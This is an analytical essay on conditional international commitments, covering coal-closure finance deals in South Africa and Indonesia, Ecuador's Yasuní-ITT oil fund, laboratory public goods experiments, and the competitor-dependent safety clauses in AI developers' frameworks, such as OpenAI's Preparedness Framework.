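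Eskom shut the last unit of its Komati coal station in October 2022. Days later the World Bank approved $497 million, nearly all of it loans, to dismantle the station and put solar panels, wind turbines and batteries on the site. South African officials later criticised the closure because jobs disappeared before the replacements were ready. Komati therefore became an argument against closing the next stations on schedule.

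The electricity shortage was a stronger argument. In 2023 Eskom cut power to parts of the country on most days of the year because its plants kept breaking down. It then postponed the closure of three more stations, Camden, Grootvlei and Hendrina, from around the middle of the decade to 2030.

The donors did not cancel the partnership over these delays. The Climate Investment Funds, which pool money from several governments, had planned to lend $500 million for the closures. In 2025 they approved a revised plan with the later dates. The donors had some reason to be lenient. Closing working power stations during a blackout would have turned many South Africans against the programme, and withholding loans for renewable power would have prolonged the shortage that was keeping the coal plants open. But South Africa learned that it could miss a central step without losing the offer.

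### Indonesia's coal deal

Indonesia's partnership, announced in November 2022, was larger and had clearer targets. A group of governments led by the United States and Japan promised $10 billion, and a group of private banks said it would try to raise another $10 billion. Indonesia's emissions from electricity were to peak in 2030 at less than 290 million tonnes, and renewable sources were to supply 34% of its power by then.

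The two sides changed these terms within a year. Their investment plan of November 2023 set a lower limit of 250 million tonnes and a higher renewable share of 44%, but applied both only to the public grid, leaving out the coal plants that factories, especially nickel smelters, build for their own use. These plants were among the fastest-growing sources of coal emissions in Indonesia, so the country could meet the new limit while its total emissions from electricity rose above the old one.

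By then the donors' offer had grown to $21.6 billion, half of it still from private banks. Grants and technical assistance made up less than 3% of the public half. According to the plan, about $97 billion of investment was needed by 2030.

Little of the money arrived in the first two years. In early 2025, Hashim Djojohadikusumo, the Indonesian president's climate envoy, called the partnership a failure because the promised American money had not come. The office that runs the partnership replied that donors had approved just over $1 billion. Both could be right, because donors often approve a loan years before a builder spends it.

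Private banks held back partly because of how Indonesia runs its electricity system. The state power company, PLN, had signed long contracts that oblige it to pay for coal power whether or not it needs the power, and the government caps the price PLN pays for coal. A new solar farm therefore had to compete with power that PLN had to pay for anyway. More foreign money could not solve this unless Indonesia also changed its rules.

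Cirebon-1, a 660-megawatt coal plant on Java, was meant to show how early closure could work. Under an arrangement with the Asian Development Bank, cheap new loans would replace the owners' existing ones, so the owners could earn their expected return sooner and close the plant in 2035 instead of 2042. In December 2025 the Indonesian government abandoned the plan, saying that Cirebon-1 was relatively modern and that older, dirtier plants should close first. Closing those plants first is a reasonable way to cut pollution, but the decision left the partnership without its best-prepared closure.

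### The American withdrawal

In early 2025, the United States told its partners it was leaving its partnerships with South Africa, Indonesia and Vietnam. Trump had revoked the government's international climate finance plan on his first day in office. Neither South Africa nor Indonesia had prompted the decision by failing to close coal plants.

South Africa lost $56 million in grants and a possible $1 billion in commercial investment. By then other donors had joined or raised their offers, so the total pledged to South Africa fell only from $13.8 billion to $12.8 billion. The American offers to Indonesia and Vietnam totaled more than $3 billion, mostly as commercial loans. Germany replaced the United States as joint leader of Indonesia's partnership.

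The other donors stayed, and neither South Africa nor Indonesia cited the withdrawal as a reason to leave. Their partnerships probably survived because several donors had made separate offers, so one could leave without releasing the others from theirs. It also helped that the United States had paid out so little that its departure stopped few projects.

The five-year limit of South Africa's original offer passed in November 2026, when the three stations whose closure had been postponed were still due to run until 2030. Indonesia's limit falls in November 2027. The United States is unlikely to return before then, since it is also leaving the UN climate convention.

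The partnerships made it much easier to see who had failed to do what than most conditional NDCs did. South Africa can name the donor that withdrew and the amount of funding lost, and donors can name the stations that stayed open. But neither side could penalize the other for failing, because the deals were political declarations and most of the loans depended on further contracts.

### Fairness and delay

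Supporters of conditional pledges start from who is responsible for climate change. Ethiopia has contributed very little to past emissions, and many of its people still have no electricity. If it had to promise one unconditional figure, it could choose a low one that hid what it might do with help, or a high one it could not afford. By splitting its target into unconditional and conditional parts, it shows rich countries what their money would buy. Pauw and colleagues called this a possible "foothold for equity".

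The condition can also describe a real obstacle. A solar plant has no fuel costs, so the price of its power depends mainly on the cost of borrowing to build it. Suppose a plant costs $1 million per megawatt, and each megawatt produces 1,750 megawatt-hours a year for 25 years. To repay the loan, its owner must earn about $41 per megawatt-hour at 5% interest and about $73 at 12%. If coal power costs $60 per megawatt-hour, solar is cheaper only where investors feel safe enough to accept a low rate. According to the International Energy Agency, capital for such projects costs at least twice as much in developing economies as in rich ones, so a promise that depends on cheap loans may be sincere.

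Critics reply that a government can make measures it should take anyway conditional on finance. It has an incentive to do so, because donors are harder to persuade to fund a measure the government has already promised to pay for. Vague conditions make this easy and give a finance minister who dislikes the measures an acceptable reason to delay them.

Recent experience in South Asia supports the critics on one point, that governments can overestimate how much a change depends on outside help. Pakistan's 2021 plan made most of its promised emissions cut depend on foreign grants and put the cost of changing its energy system at $101 billion. The grants did not come on that scale, but in 2024 the country imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels, largely because households and factories wanted to escape expensive and unreliable grid power. India had promised that half its generating capacity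 would be free of fossil fuels by 2030, with the help of technology transfer and low-cost international finance. It reached that share in 2025.

Cheap panels made both results possible, and neither result proves that governments wrote the original conditions dishonestly. Solar power is also an unusually easy case. Falling prices are not expected to compensate the owners of a coal plant for closing it early, or to find new work for the miners who supply it. A government could answer much of the criticism by reviewing its conditions as prices change and asking for money only for steps it still cannot afford, such as these.

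Donors could do more to test whether a government's condition is sincere. When rich countries don't pay, they can't tell a government that needed the money from one that was using the condition as an excuse, because both do the same thing. If a donor offers a suitable sum for a specific step and the government still refuses, the donor can see that the condition was an excuse. The partnerships with South Africa and Indonesia came closer to such a test than most climate finance has. But donors offered mainly loans for changes that also needed grants, so the delays could reflect either unwillingness or a lack of suitable money.

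## Ecuador's offer to leave Yasuní oil in the ground for payment

Ecuador made a similar offer in 2007, fourteen years before South Africa's coal deal, and set the price itself. President Rafael Correa told the UN General Assembly that his country would not drill in three untapped Amazon oil fields if other countries paid about half the revenue it would give up. The Ishpingo, Tambococha and Tiputini (ITT) fields lie under Yasuní National Park, one of the most species-rich places on Earth. The park is also home to the Tagaeri and Taromenane, Indigenous peoples who avoid contact with outsiders.

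The fields held an estimated 846 million barrels of oil, about a fifth of Ecuador's reserves, according to *The Yasuni-ITT Initiative in Ecuador* (2013), a digest from the UN Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD). The government valued the oil at $7.2 billion and asked for $3.6 billion over 13 years. Leaving the oil unburned would keep 407 million tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the air, roughly what France emits in a year. Ecuador was asking for about $4.25 a barrel, or $8.85 per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided.

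Ecuador was already leaving the oil in the ground when it made the offer, so the offer set an exit condition. Ecuador would be free to drill if the money did not come.

### How the fund worked

Ecuador and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) set up a trust fund on 3 August 2010. The government would invest the contributions in renewable energy projects, which would make yearly payments to support forests and social programmes. Contributors had little say over the spending because the government held three of the six votes on the steering committee, and its chairperson could break ties. Correa had publicly rejected any foreign control over spending decisions in January 2010, according to Mongabay's *An Analysis of the Historic Yasuní Fund Agreement* (2010).

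Anyone who gave at least $50,000 received a guarantee certificate for the amount given. If the government decided to start prospecting for oil in the ITT fields, the holder could claim the money back. Under UNDP's *Standard Administrative Arrangement (SAA) for the Ecuador Yasuni ITT Trust Fund*, the contract for donors, the certificates had no expiry date and earned no interest.

The certificates gave a later government little reason to keep the promise. If the fund had raised the full $3.6 billion, a new president could have repaid it, sold oil originally valued at twice as much, and kept the power stations. Inflation would also have reduced the debt's real value. At 3% a year, $100 repaid after 20 years buys what $55 bought at the start.

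Donors could not be sure of repayment either. The contract set aside for repayment only money that the fund had not yet committed to projects, and according to Mongabay's analysis, it was unclear what would happen to money already spent. Donors would have had to claim any remaining amount from the government that had broken its promise. Correa had already stopped paying some of Ecuador's foreign bonds in December 2008, calling them illegitimate.

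Ecuador's constitution bound later governments only weakly. It bans oil extraction in protected areas but lets the president ask for an exception in the "national interest", as AFP's *Ecuador dumps Amazon 'nature-for-oil' scheme* (2013) explains.

Another flaw in the design was that the fund could close before raising $3.6 billion. Each certificate recorded how many tonnes of carbon dioxide the contribution had avoided, calculated from that day's price for an EU emissions allowance. The fund would close once the certificates covered 407 million tonnes, so it needed an average allowance price of at least $8.85 to raise the full amount. By August 2013 allowances cost about $6, and at that price the fund would have closed after raising around $2.4 billion.

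### Who paid and who refused

Ecuador reserved the right to end the initiative and refund donors if contributions did not reach $100 million by the end of 2011. In January 2012 the government announced that contributions had reached $116 million. But this figure included pledges and $47 million of German aid that would never enter the fund. UNDP's *2012 Annual Report of the Ecuador Yasuní ITT Trust Fund* (2013) shows that the fund had received about $2.6 million by the deadline. Ecuador interpreted its condition generously and kept the offer open, much as Eisenhower and Clinton had chosen not to use their exit conditions.

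The table shows what contributors had promised to the fund and paid by 16 August 2013, in millions of dollars.

| Contributor | Promised | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 44.1 | 3.9 |
| Wallonia (Belgium) | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Spain | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Luxembourg | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Indonesia | 1.0 | 0 |
| All others | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Total | 52.2 | 10.2 |

Italy accounted for more than four-fifths of the money promised. In September 2012 it had agreed to a debt swap, in which a creditor forgives a debt and the debtor spends the money on an agreed purpose. Italy's contribution was due in instalments, and only the first had arrived. The other contributors had paid about three-quarters of what they promised, so the fund's main problem was that few governments had promised anything. The governments of the United States, China and Japan do not appear in its accounts.

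Germany's refusal was the most important because the country had been one of the initiative's strongest supporters, with backing from all parties in its parliament. But Dirk Niebel, who became development minister in 2009, opposed paying into the fund. In June 2011 his deputy Gudrun Kopp told a parliamentary committee that a direct payment would set "a precedent that could ultimately prove very costly". Germany then agreed to spend $47 million over three years on the park itself, which let it support conservation without paying Ecuador to leave the oil in the ground.

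Ecuador's own totals were much higher than the UN's. *Sell the oil deposits!* (Bucaram, Fernandez and Grijalva, 2016) puts the pledges at $336 million by 2013. The difference is probably mostly aid outside the fund, which Ecuador's negotiators had also counted the year before. Even $336 million was only about 9% of the target.

### The end of the offer

On 15 August 2013 Correa ended the initiative, saying "The world has failed us" and that Ecuador had asked for shared responsibility, not charity. By his count the initiative had collected $13.3 million, or 0.37% of the target. Ecuador Times reported that this total included about $2 million in a separate Ecuadorian trust. It also reported the German development ministry's response that Correa had "exclusive responsibility" for the failure.

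The refund clause worked, though under the easiest conditions, since the fund had spent nothing on projects. UNDP's *Ecuador Yasuni Capital Window*, the fund's accounts, shows that the fund had returned $8.6 million by the end of 2014. The steering committee had conditionally approved one small hydroelectric plant, but the fund never paid for it.

Ecuador's National Assembly approved drilling in October 2013, and Correa promised it would affect less than 1% of the park. The state oil company began drilling in 2016 and was pumping oil by September.

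### The referendum of 2023

Campaigners had tried to force a national vote soon after Correa's announcement. The electoral council rejected their petition in 2014, ruling that many of the signatures were invalid. The campaigners fought on in the courts for nine years, and in May 2023 the Constitutional Court allowed the vote. On 20 August about 59% of those who chose yes or no voted to keep the oil underground indefinitely. The court had given the government one year to withdraw from the fields if the vote passed.

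Voters thus ordered the remaining oil left in the ground without the payment Correa had sought. But by then the fields had wells, workers and a pipeline. Kawymeno, the only community of the Waorani people in the production area, had favoured continued drilling, and many of its members worked for the state oil company, Petroecuador. Most Waorani wanted the drilling to stop, according to Primicias' *Ecuador hizo en 2023 una inédita consulta contra la extracción*.

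The government of President Daniel Noboa announced on 28 August 2024, a few days before the deadline, that it had closed the first of 247 wells. It had already told the court that one well was out of use in June and that 246 remained, according to Primicias' *Gobierno cerró el primer pozo del campo ITT este 28 de agosto* (2024). The announcement may therefore have changed nothing. The government planned to dismantle the site over five years, and two years after the vote it had shut ten wells, according to CuencaHighLife's *Two years after voters ordered an end to Yasuni oil production*.

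In March 2025, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights also ordered Ecuador to stop oil operations in the block immediately to protect the Tagaeri and Taromenane. A year later, Ecuador was still failing to comply with key parts of the ruling, according to Human Rights Watch's *Ecuador government defies court ordered oil ban* (2026). The campaign group Yasunidos had meanwhile sued the government in the Constitutional Court.

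Output has fallen only slightly, from 43,416 barrels a day when the first closure was announced to close to 40,000 in June 2026 (Richani, *Petroecuador Oil & Gas Production Reaches 370,000 BOED in June*, 2026). That September, a blown fuse stopped 161 wells (Silva, *Fuse Failure Shuts 161 Ecuador Oil Wells at Referendum-Hit ITT Block*, 2026), so at least that many had been running. Waorani protesters had marked the third anniversary of the vote by demanding that the government speed up the closure (La República, *Indígenas Waorani de Ecuador exigen cumplir con cierre de bloque petrolero*, 2026).

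Money is the most obvious reason for the delay. In January 2025 the fields supplied 11.9% of Petroecuador's output, according to AméricaEconomía. At $60 a barrel, 40,000 barrels a day bring in almost $900 million a year before costs. The trust fund would have brought in about $280 million a year if it had met its target.

### Why other countries did not pay

Correa blamed the rest of the world, and the structure of the offer partly supports his complaint. If each tonne of carbon dioxide does $30 of damage, leaving the oil in the ground would be worth about $12 billion to the world, more than three times what Ecuador asked for. A country that suffers 4% of that damage would avoid about $490 million in harm by paying its proportional share of $144 million. But it would do even better if others paid the whole sum, so every country had a reason to wait.

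The refund clause removed part of this problem, since a country that paid while others did not could expect to get some or all of its money back. It did not reduce the temptation to let others pay. The fund also needed little money by the standards of climate policy, less than 0.3% of the $100 billion a year that rich countries had promised at Copenhagen. Free-riding can explain why so few governments contributed, but it does not explain the position of Germany, which spent more on the park than Italy had promised to the fund and objected only to how Ecuador wanted to be paid.

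Kopp's fear of a precedent explains the German decision better. If Ecuador could charge for leaving oil under a forest, other countries could too, and supporters hoped they would. According to Mongabay's analysis, the plan would make a real difference to the climate only if countries such as Peru, Bolivia and Nigeria copied it. The economist Bård Harstad, whose argument Bucaram and colleagues summarise, compared the offer to a ransom demand, with the park as the hostage. The comparison is harsh, because Ecuador owned the oil and was offering to bear half the cost. But a donor would face the problem it describes even if it trusted Ecuador completely.

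Bucaram and colleagues put more weight on poor design. They argue that a certificate was only a good-faith promise, and that the constitution required Correa to leave office by 2017. They also doubt that the climate would have gained much, since buyers could easily have replaced Ecuador's oil with oil from elsewhere. In their simulations, a certificate priced to account for heavy replacement and other uncertainties would have sold for at least 60% less than an ordinary carbon credit. Credits averaged $16 a tonne in 2009, so a certificate would have been worth at most $6.40, below the $8.85 that Ecuador needed. But this estimate covers only carbon, and many donors cared at least as much about the forest and its people.

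One proposed alternative is for Ecuador to sell or lease the right to extract the oil to buyers who would leave it in the ground. This would give buyers a clearer legal claim, but a later government could still cancel the lease or take back the oil. Smaller payments for each year without drilling would have protected donors better. Donors could have stopped paying as soon as Ecuador started drilling, and a new government would have had a reason each year to wait.

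Ecuador's other oil plans gave donors a further reason to doubt its offer. While it raised money for the ITT fields, the government was considering drilling in neighboring Block 31 and planned to offer at least ten new concessions elsewhere in the Amazon. In a statement printed in REDD-Monitor's *Ecuador plans to drill for oil in the Yasuni National Park* (2013), the economist Joan Martínez Alier accused Correa of undermining the initiative from within since 2009, though he also blamed Niebel. Ecuador had to make some preparations to drill in the ITT fields, because nobody would pay it to give up drilling it could not do. New drilling elsewhere was not needed for this purpose, and it reduced what donors would get for their money.

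Villca and San Lucas (2015), in a legal study of the fund, blame both weak international cooperation and the contradictions of Ecuador's government. The evidence fits both explanations, but the problems on Ecuador's side were easier to fix. Ecuador could have halted its other projects and offered better terms. Germany would still have objected to the precedent, and without Germany other governments had less reason to think the fund would reach its target.

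A national vote and orders from two courts have not stopped the drilling since 2023, so the donors' doubts about later governments look reasonable. But these events are an imperfect guide to what would have happened to a fully funded promise, because a president who wanted to break it would have had to find investors, build a pipeline and repay the donors before selling any oil, whereas Noboa has only had to leave the wells running.

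## What experiments and models show about conditional promises

Elections, prices and wars changed at the same time as other countries' behaviour in the nuclear and climate cases, so it is hard to tell how much the condition mattered. Economists can isolate its effect in a laboratory by changing only what the other players do.

The experiments mostly use public goods games, in which each player can keep money or put it into a common pot that benefits everyone. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) put 44 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. Each token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, including the contributor. The group got back 1.6 tokens in total, but the contributor got only 0.4, so a student who cared only about money would contribute nothing.

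Each student filled in a table with how much they would give if the others gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token and so on up to 20. The experimenters then picked one member of each group at random and used the table to set that student's contribution based on what the other three had given, so the answers could cost real money. Because the students played only once and anonymously, nobody could profit later from a reputation for generosity.

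Half of the 44 students were conditional cooperators, meaning they gave more when others gave more. Only four of them matched the others exactly, and most of the rest tended to give somewhat less than the others had. Thirteen students gave nothing whatever the others did. Six roughly matched the others up to ten tokens and then gave less as the others gave more. Some students may have copied the others out of confusion, although all of them had correctly answered ten questions about the payoffs before they began.

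Later experiments support the main result. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, combined 17 repetitions of the Zurich design, with more than 7,000 participants, and found that conditional cooperation was the most common pattern. Many people gave nothing, and very few gave a fixed amount regardless of what others gave. *Social Comparison and Pro-Social Behavior*, a field experiment on charitable giving, also provides evidence of conditional cooperation outside the laboratory.

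### Why giving falls over repeated rounds

When people play a public goods game several times, they usually give less and less. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) had 140 students fill in the same kind of table and play ten rounds, in a newly mixed group each time. In every round the students said how much they expected the others to give. According to their tables, 55% were conditional cooperators and 23% were free riders who gave nothing. The average contribution started at about 8 tokens and fell by roughly 0.6 tokens a round.

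Fischbacher and Gächter showed in simulations that giving would have declined even without the free riders. They replaced the students with identical players who followed the average table, giving about one token plus 42.5% of the others' average contribution. If everyone starts at 8 tokens and expects the others to repeat their last contribution, the average falls to 4.4 in the next round, then to 2.8 and 2.1, and settles at about 1.7. When the simulated players instead gave exactly what they expected the others to give, giving stayed at 8.

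The real groups still declined, but more slowly, because students changed their expectations gradually, giving more weight to their earlier expectations than to what they had just seen.

The same decline could happen between governments that answer each other's climate targets with slightly weaker ones, even if none of them intends to cheat. Governments differ from student subjects, though, and can negotiate with partners they know. A halt to nuclear tests leaves less room for such a decline, since a government cannot easily answer a rival's halt with slightly less restraint.

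### What citizens want when other countries cut or cheat

A democratic government can threaten to abandon its climate policy if other countries abandon theirs, but the threat is more believable if voters would support it. *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (Tingley and Tomz, 2013) examines whether they would. In a 2009 poll in the United States and 12 European countries, an average of 79% of respondents wanted their side to do as much as it could against climate change even if others did less. In a World Bank poll of 16 countries, 86% wanted their country to act whether or not the coming Copenhagen conference reached an agreement, and 8% wanted it to act only if the others agreed.

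These figures suggest much less conditional cooperation than in the laboratory, but the respondents' answers had no financial consequences for them. Support for acting regardless of what other countries do was at least as high among people who expected climate policy to raise energy prices as among those who did not. This is reassuring, but it does not show whether their support would last once they had to pay those prices. Tingley and Tomz ask why governments do so little if their citizens are this willing. They suggest that interest groups may block action, or that leaders may hold back to win concessions from other countries.

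They then asked 708 American adults how the United States should respond to five scenarios, in which most other countries increased their fossil fuel use greatly or slightly, kept it steady, or reduced it slightly or greatly. The scale ran from −100, for a large American increase, to 100, for a large American cut. The average score was 53 when others kept their use steady, and it did not fall when others increased theirs. It rose to 64 when others made small cuts and above 70 when they made large ones.

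The average stayed steady even though some respondents reacted in opposite ways. When other countries moved from steady use to a small increase, 7% of respondents wanted the United States to do less, but 9% wanted it to do more to make up for the difference. Across all five scenarios, 55% of respondents never changed their answer and 23% consistently followed other countries. The sample contained more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans, but the pattern was similar in both groups.

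Respondents were much more willing to punish a polluter in other ways. Tingley and Tomz described a country that had promised to use less fossil fuel and then used far more. They told half the respondents that the country had made an ordinary promise and the other half that it had signed a treaty.

| What the United States should do | After an ordinary promise | After a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Use more fossil fuel itself | 3% | 2% |
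| Criticise the country publicly | 48% | 59% |
| Cut off trade with the country | 37% | 51% |

Cutting off trade would cost Americans money too, and the respondents might have been less willing to do it if they had been shown the cost. The results still help explain why other countries did not weaken their climate targets when the United States left the Paris Agreement. Few voters would have demanded weaker targets. Burning more coal would have hurt every country, including those that had kept their promises, while a trade measure can single out the country that broke its promise.

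Conditional pledges also seem to do little to persuade foreign voters. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, ran three experiments in ten high-emitting countries. Only unconditional pledges by other governments increased public support for more ambitious policy. A government might still use a conditional offer to bargain privately with other governments, which these experiments did not test.

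### Free-riding or conflict at home

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger made a broader argument. They reasoned that if fear of free riders drove climate policy, governments would match one another's policies and do little without an agreement that limited free-riding. They found that neither prediction fitted the record, and concluded that domestic conflicts between groups that gain from climate policy and groups that lose from it explain more. Kennard and Schnakenberg published a reply, *Comment*, in the same journal in 2023.

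The two predictions do not settle whether a country is free-riding. Suppose each tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage worldwide, and one country suffers a tenth of it. That country gains from every cut that costs it less than $10 a tonne, whatever other countries do. It therefore makes those cuts without an agreement and does not match other countries' policies. But it is still free-riding, because it does not make the cuts that cost between $10 and $100 a tonne, from which the world as a whole would gain.

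Free-riding can explain why nearly all countries promise less than the Paris goals require. Domestic conflict better explains sudden changes, such as New Zealand's after its 2023 election, because the election did not change the country's share of the world's climate damage. A foreign government's conditional offer is unlikely to matter much in such a conflict unless it changes which domestic groups gain or lose.

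### Pledging and grading

*An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tests whether a pledge-and-review system like the Paris Agreement's increases contributions. In the experiment, 195 students in Germany played in groups of five.

Each student had 5 black chips worth 10 cents each and 15 red chips worth €1 each, which stood for cheap and expensive ways of cutting emissions. Every chip contributed paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, a "catastrophe" would cost each member €20. Each chip beyond 50 lowered the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points, which was worth another 40 cents to each member on average. Past that point, a student who contributed a red chip lost €1 and got back 45 cents, while the group gained €2.25.

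The students chose a target for the group, pledged individual contributions and then contributed in two stages. They could see what everyone had pledged and given, but the pledges were not binding. In three versions of the game they also graded one another, either after the pledges, between the two stages, or at the end.

Grading affected pledges and targets more than contributions. Students in the graded versions made higher pledges, and in two of the three versions they also chose clearly higher targets. Contributions rose most when the grades came at the end, where students gave 19% more than those who received no grades and the average chance of catastrophe fell from 84% to 62%. The increase in contributions was on the borderline of statistical significance (P = 0.112). With only about ten groups per version, the experiment could have missed a real effect of this size, or chance could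 have produced the increase.

Students' early contributions mattered more. Eleven of the 39 groups gave at least 75 chips, and only one of those groups contained a student who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage. Six groups gave 50 chips or fewer, and they had between one and two such students on average. The other students in those groups saw this and gave less in the second stage. When students graded one another between the stages, contributions affected the grades, but pledges had no measurable effect.

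In this experiment the students could ignore their pledges. The economist Bård Harstad modelled a stricter procedure in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (2018), in which each party proposes its own contribution and all parties must accept the whole set before it takes effect. He found that the pledges would still be inefficient. A laboratory test of a simplified version had better results than his theory predicted, perhaps because cautious players could use their proposals to learn how cooperative the others were without risking money.

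### A promise that fits two outcomes

Letting all promises take effect together removes the risk of going first, but the parties also need to know which outcome their promises require. Suppose two countries each promise to cut emissions by 20%, or by 30% if the other also cuts by 30%. The EU's 2007 offer had a similar structure. Both countries keep their word if they both cut by 30%, but also if they both cut by 20%, because then neither has met the other's condition for going further. Each can therefore wait at 20% for the other to move, perhaps for ever.

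The countries could solve this by agreeing in advance that the highest set of cuts consistent with everyone's promises takes effect. To find it, an administrator would start every country at its highest promised cut, lower the cut of any country whose condition wasn't met, and repeat the check until no country's cut had to change. In this example both conditions hold at 30%, so both countries must cut by 30%. Starting at 20% and raising only the countries whose conditions already held would leave both at 20%.

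A country that prefers 30% each to 20% each takes no risk by making the conditional promise under this rule, because it never has to cut by 30% while the other country cuts by only 20%. It might do better by promising only 20% if it expected the other to cut by 30% anyway, but it gains nothing by holding back if the other will cut by 30% only in return.

With more countries, the exact condition matters a great deal. In the earlier example of ten equal countries, each would raise its cut from 20% to 30% if the other nine averaged at least 25%. Under the new rule, up to four countries could refuse to go above 20% and the other six would still have to cut by 30%. Every country might then hope to be one of the four. If each country instead required all the others to reach 30%, nobody could free-ride, but any one country could keep everyone at 20% by refusing to go higher.

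The mathematician Jobst Heitzig argues that binding conditional commitments of this kind can produce efficient results among parties that would otherwise contribute nothing. In 2018 the economists Andreas Reischmann and Jörg Oechssler ran a laboratory test of a simple version, in which players could offer to contribute if enough others did. Their groups contributed more than groups in an ordinary public goods game. But the experimenters collected the contributions automatically, so no player could break a promise.

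In 2011, Heitzig and two colleagues proposed a way to handle broken promises. A country that misses its target owes more in the next period and the others owe less, so the total stays the same. Suppose two countries each owe a cut of 30 units and one delivers only 20. With a strong enough adjustment, the defaulter might owe 40 the next year and its partner 20. The partner can then punish the defaulter without abandoning the common goal, which simple tit-for-tat would not allow. The scheme still depends on the defaulter choosing to repay and on everyone agreeing about how much it delivered.

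An administrator could not have applied such a procedure to most of the offers made around the Copenhagen summit, because their conditions were too vague.

### One commitment for everyone

In the 2015 article *Price carbon: I will if you will*, David MacKay and three colleagues proposed a simpler way to link promises. They wanted governments to negotiate a single carbon price that all of them would charge, instead of choosing separate targets. A government that agreed to a higher price would raise everyone else's price as well as its own.

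The Zurich game shows why this changes the incentives. Normally, a player who gives one more token loses it and gets back 0.4. Suppose instead all four players must give the lowest amount any of them pledges. If everyone raises their pledge by one token, each player loses one token and gets back 1.6. A purely selfish player should now pledge all 20 tokens, since a low pledge no longer lets anyone benefit from larger contributions by the others.

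Real countries differ more than the players in this example. A carbon price that is easy for Norway to bear could be very hard for Ethiopia, and the country that wants the lowest price can hold down the price for everyone else. MacKay and his colleagues therefore proposed paying poorer countries to join at a higher price. In later laboratory negotiations, players with different costs and benefits cooperated more when they bargained over a uniform commitment. Governments would also need a fair way to compare carbon prices, because a country could charge the agreed price but offset it by cutting other fuel taxes or subsidising its factories.

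### Models of AI races

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines whether promises could slow a race between AI developers. In its model, pairs of developers compete for a large prize. Each round, a safe developer pays a small cost and advances one step, while an unsafe developer pays nothing and advances 1.5 steps but may lose everything in a disaster. The population has 100 developers, who tend to copy the strategies that earn the most.

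The outcome without promises depends on the chance of disaster. If s is the speed of an unsafe developer, the model has two thresholds:

1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), or about 33% and 78% when s is 1.5.

Above 78%, developers choose safety out of self-interest. Between 33 and 78%, they would earn more if they all developed safely, but most develop unsafely. Below 33%, they earn more if they all develop unsafely, because the benefit of finishing sooner outweighs the risk. Han and colleagues treat unsafe development below 33% as desirable innovation that regulators should not punish.

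That conclusion follows from counting only the developers' own earnings. In the model, a disaster makes the careless developer lose its prize but harms nobody else. If a disaster also harmed the public, safety could be better for society at risks far below 33%.

Han and colleagues then let developers promise to be safe if their competitor makes the same promise. Developers who refuse may take risks without penalty, but those who promise and cheat face punishment. Across part of the middle range, the most successful strategy was to promise, keep the promise with competitors who had also promised, take risks with those who had not, and punish cheats. Unsafe behaviour became less common there, and developers remained free to take risks where doing so was beneficial in the model. The results were similar when an outside institution punished the cheats.

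This success depended on strong punishment. In the main example, a punished cheat slows from 1.5 steps a round to 0.5, half the speed of a safe developer. Punishing also slows the punisher. Few developers cheat when the punisher loses only 0.3 steps a round, but when it loses a full step, which stops it completely, some make the promise and cheat anyway. A competitor clause is a weaker remedy because a developer that drops its own safety measures speeds itself up but does not slow the cheat down.

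The model also assumes that every violation is detected and that there are no false alarms. At the model's speeds, a safe developer needs 100 rounds to finish a race of 100 steps. If an outside institution can slow a cheat to 0.5 steps per round only after discovering the violation, a cheat who stays hidden for more than 50 rounds still finishes first. If the safe developer has to punish the cheat itself and slows to 0.7 steps per round as a result, the cheat needs to stay hidden for only about 36 rounds.

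However, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race that can become more dangerous when teams know more about one another's capabilities. Each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed, and a team that knows a rival is close behind has a stronger reason to cut corners. Developers who want to check one another's safety promises may therefore need a way to do so without revealing exactly how far each has got.

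## AI developers' safety commitments that depend on competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published safety commitments that depend on what other AI developers do. OpenAI set an exit condition, under which it could relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic once had a similar condition, but since February 2026 it has relied mainly on entry conditions, under which it would delay its work if it had a clear lead or if its rivals were careful enough.

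### OpenAI's exit condition

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A High model makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping people with basic technical training to create a known biological weapon. A Critical model creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

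The trigger for relaxing these safeguards is that another developer creates or releases a High or Critical system "without instituting comparable safeguards". If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may require less of itself in the same area of capability, on four conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
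- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's.
- It shares information to support that claim.

The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Once a rival has released a dangerous model without safeguards, anyone who wants to misuse such a model can use that one. OpenAI could therefore conclude that loosening its own safeguards would add little risk, and every other developer could reason the same way.

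The promise to stay more protective than the rival limits how far a developer can lower its safeguards, but that limit falls whenever the rival lowers its own. Suppose three developers have safeguards that score 80 out of 100, and all three have adopted OpenAI's clause. None of them can lower its safeguards first, so they all stay at 80. If a fourth developer with no such clause releases a dangerous model with safeguards of 30, the other three may drop to 31. If the fourth later falls to 10, they may drop to 11.

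Because OpenAI must announce any use of the clause, outsiders can monitor it more easily than most of the conditions in the nuclear and climate cases. But a rival's behaviour can also affect OpenAI's decisions without an announcement. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends whether a new model's safeguards are good enough, and it considers the existing risk from other companies' models among other factors. A careless release elsewhere might therefore persuade the group to accept weaker safeguards without a formal change to the requirements. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees them.

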